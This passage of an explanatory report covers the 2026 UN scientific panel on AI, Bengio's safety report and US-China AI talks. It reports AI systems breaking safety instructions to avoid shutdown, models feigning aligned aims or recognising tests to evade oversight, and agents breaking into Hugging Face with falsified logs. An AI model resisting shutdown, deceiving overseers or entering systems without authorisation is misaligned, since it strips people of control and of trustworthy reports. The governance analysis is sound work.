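More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the same month Bengio's second report came out. No country may have more than two members. China has Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and the United States has Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

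A month after Bengio published a report with no American nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel, he was co-chairing the UN Panel, which had two American members. These members did not replace a US government nominee. The Department of Commerce had chosen the American nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel, whereas members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity and represent no government.

| | Bengio's report | UN Panel |
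|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support it | The General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus |
| Choice of experts | Governments name advisers, and Bengio appoints the writers | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Subject in 2026 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except in the military |
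| China and the United States in 2026 | One Chinese nominee, no American | Two members from each, in a personal capacity |
| What the experts commit to | Nominees give technical feedback | Members affirm broad agreement with the findings |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |
| Secretariat | Mostly Britain's AI Security Institute | UN staff |

The UN Panel has a stronger mandate than the International AI Safety Report. A resolution of the whole General Assembly carries more weight than a statement Britain issued at its own summit, and the resolution created a standing body that reports annually.

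The broader mandate has drawbacks. The members must cover farming, schools, jobs and human rights as well as loss of control, and they may not examine military AI, one of the areas where rival governments would have most reason to hand decisions to machines.

Neither the UN Panel nor the International AI Safety Report gives governments line-by-line approval, as the climate panel does. The UN cannot review or approve the Panel's findings, and the Panel's disclaimer says that the text does not represent the views of the UN or any government. A member state can disown a Panel finding it dislikes as easily as one in the Safety Report.

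### What the Panel wrote about control

On 1 July, less than four months after their first meeting, the UN Panel's members released a text that they called preliminary. Its executive summary is blunter about control than Bengio's reports had been: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The Panel added that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were already accumulating. In laboratories, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

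The members wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people grant systems more agency. They judged existing oversight inadequate for managing this risk because it did not reliably catch models that pretend to share their developers' aims or that recognise tests. In February, the International AI Safety Report had said there was too little evidence to tell whether the early signs would develop into a risk of loss of control.

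The two texts aren't quite in conflict, because a risk can grow while remaining very small, and the Panel did not say in these passages how large it was. A rise in the chance of losing control from 1% to 5% would be significant growth, as would a rise from 5% to 20%. A government with the payoffs in the first section would still prefer to race alone at 5% but would prefer mutual restraint at 20%.

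The members' summary also left out the range of expert opinion that Bengio had recorded in every edition. This makes the warning easier to remember but less useful for finding out why people disagree. The omission doesn't show that all 40 members agree, since the disclaimer says that none of them has to endorse every point. It would therefore be wrong to cite the sentence about missing methods as the opinion of the two Chinese or the two American members.

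The Panel shares Bengio's rule against prescribing policy but interpreted it more loosely. Its members wrote that the move to agents "demands action", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to settle who controlled a system when it caused harm. The attack on Hugging Face began ten days after they published this.

The UN text does share one phrase with the earlier reports. The members wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", the term Bengio had used in January 2025. Bengio was a co-chair, so he may have introduced the term himself. In a government's document, it would be good evidence that officials had read his work.

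### The Geneva dialogue

The Panel wrote its text for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the UN had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue in the same resolution and gave the Dialogue no power to regulate. At the launch of the text, Guterres told governments not to wait, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

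His remark describes how a scientific panel can help create a shared baseline. Once every government has received the same findings in public, none can credibly claim ignorance, and each knows that the others can't either. But a government that knows a rival has received a warning may still not know whether the rival believes it.

*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, 2026) carried interviews on the eve of the meeting with Bengio and the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. The co-chairs spoke mainly about the benefits of AI and the risk that poorer countries would fall behind. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia noted that the leading developers are concentrated in two countries, which leaves the rest with many questions. Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

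*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that warning in full and did not dispute it. Like China Daily's coverage of the February report, this is not an endorsement.

### How Washington and Beijing returned to AI talks

The two governments had talked about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina.

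President Trump and President Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". His concern was misuse by people. A month earlier, developers had begun restricting models that were unusually good at finding software flaws.

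Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical engagement instead of political talks, the opposite of its 2024 approach. The first round of talks nevertheless took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round.

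Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reported that, before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about dangers including cyberattacks by non-state groups and uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents. The second risk is much closer to loss of control than anything the administration had emphasised in 2025.

### What each side announced

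On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines cleverer than people. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

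InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the announcement, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

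Both governments said more about human control of AI in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech on the 10th in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on the 19th that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control.

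The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

As one example, Bessent told CNBC that day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the most specific commitment on human control that anyone attributed to both leaders in 2026, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. The commitment also concerns military AI, which the UN Panel is not allowed to study.

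In these statements, as reported in the press, neither government cited Bengio's report or the UN Panel's, or used the phrase "loss of control". Both came close to the idea, though, when Xi spoke of AI always remaining under human control and Bessent spoke of uncontrolled agents and human command. At Bletchley, the two governments had accepted only that "issues of control" might bring substantial risks.

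The exchange due by November is harder to confirm. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but at a leaders' meeting that covered many other subjects. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that officials were settling the agenda and participants. The governments had therefore arranged a round within the deadline, but the report does not prove that they held it.

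### Why the incident channel could matter more than the statements

It is easy for a leader to say that humans should control AI. Wu Zhaohui had said so for China at Bletchley, and even a government that did not believe in the danger could say it. American statements are somewhat better evidence of concern, because the same administration had declined to talk about safety in Paris in 2025.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, Beijing thought it 50% likely that Washington took loss of control seriously, and only about 17% likely after Vance's speech. If a worried American government had a 60% chance of making remarks like Bessent's, and an unworried one a 20% chance, then hearing those remarks would raise Beijing's estimate to about 38%, still well short of the two-thirds needed for restraint.

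Suppose Washington uses the new channel to report an embarrassing failure by an American company's agents before anyone else finds out. A worried government might do this with probability 0.6, and an unworried one with probability 0.1, since it would be admitting weakness for no benefit it cared about. Beijing's estimate that Washington is worried would rise from 38% to about 78%, which is above the threshold and a larger change than several speeches would produce.

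Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an agent's unauthorised entry into computer systems was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold might exclude the Hugging Face break-in and the early warnings most useful for judging loss of control.

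Even a good channel for talks does not restrain the governments using it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still thought the talks could help each government understand the risks and gain some confidence in the other.

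### Where the shared concern came from

China's concern is the easiest to place in time, because its officials had raised the issue of human control before Bengio's report existed. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen continue that position and can be explained without the February report or the July break-in.

The American position changed during 2026, and the timing suggests that incidents prompted the change. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors. In September, after agents had broken into Hugging Face, he added uncontrolled agents to the list. The experts who spoke to VOA also discussed the incident channel in terms of cases like this one. This inference rests on the order of events, since Bessent did not say what had changed his mind, and the Chinese side may have put the subject on the agenda.

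Bengio's report is the least likely of the three explanations for either government. Five months before the break-in, it had warned of agents that deceive their overseers, but Washington had by then removed its name from the panel. No official in the talks is known to have cited the report as a reason. It could still have helped indirectly, because officials who had read it or heard its terms from scientists would have recognised the falsified logs as a known problem instead of a strange malfunction. Such influence leaves few traces, so it is plausible but hard to give much weight.

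The UN Panel's text has a similar problem. It described the danger well shortly before the incident, but the two governments chose to discuss that danger in their own trade negotiation. Trump was willing to make rules with Xi that he would not accept from an international body. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

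### The prospects for a third edition

The UN Panel's next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The next edition of Bengio's report has no guaranteed date, because neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul agreement set a schedule.

Until the participating countries choose a long-term host, Britain would be responsible for a third edition by default. The UN is a possible host now that it has a panel that Bengio helps to lead, but moving the report there would tie it to an institution that Washington distrusts. If the report also took on the Panel's mandate, it could no longer cover military AI.

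There is also less need for two reports than in February, when Bengio narrowed his to leave the broader effects of AI to the UN, because the Panel has since written about loss of control as well. A third edition could be worth producing if it explained where experts disagree and how the incidents of 2026 bear on each side's reasons, which the Panel's short passages do not do.

The United States could rejoin the report just by naming one adviser, as it did in 2024 and 2025, without endorsing any of the text. Its talks with China show that it is willing to discuss uncontrolled agents with its main rival, so the subject alone is unlikely to keep it from rejoining.
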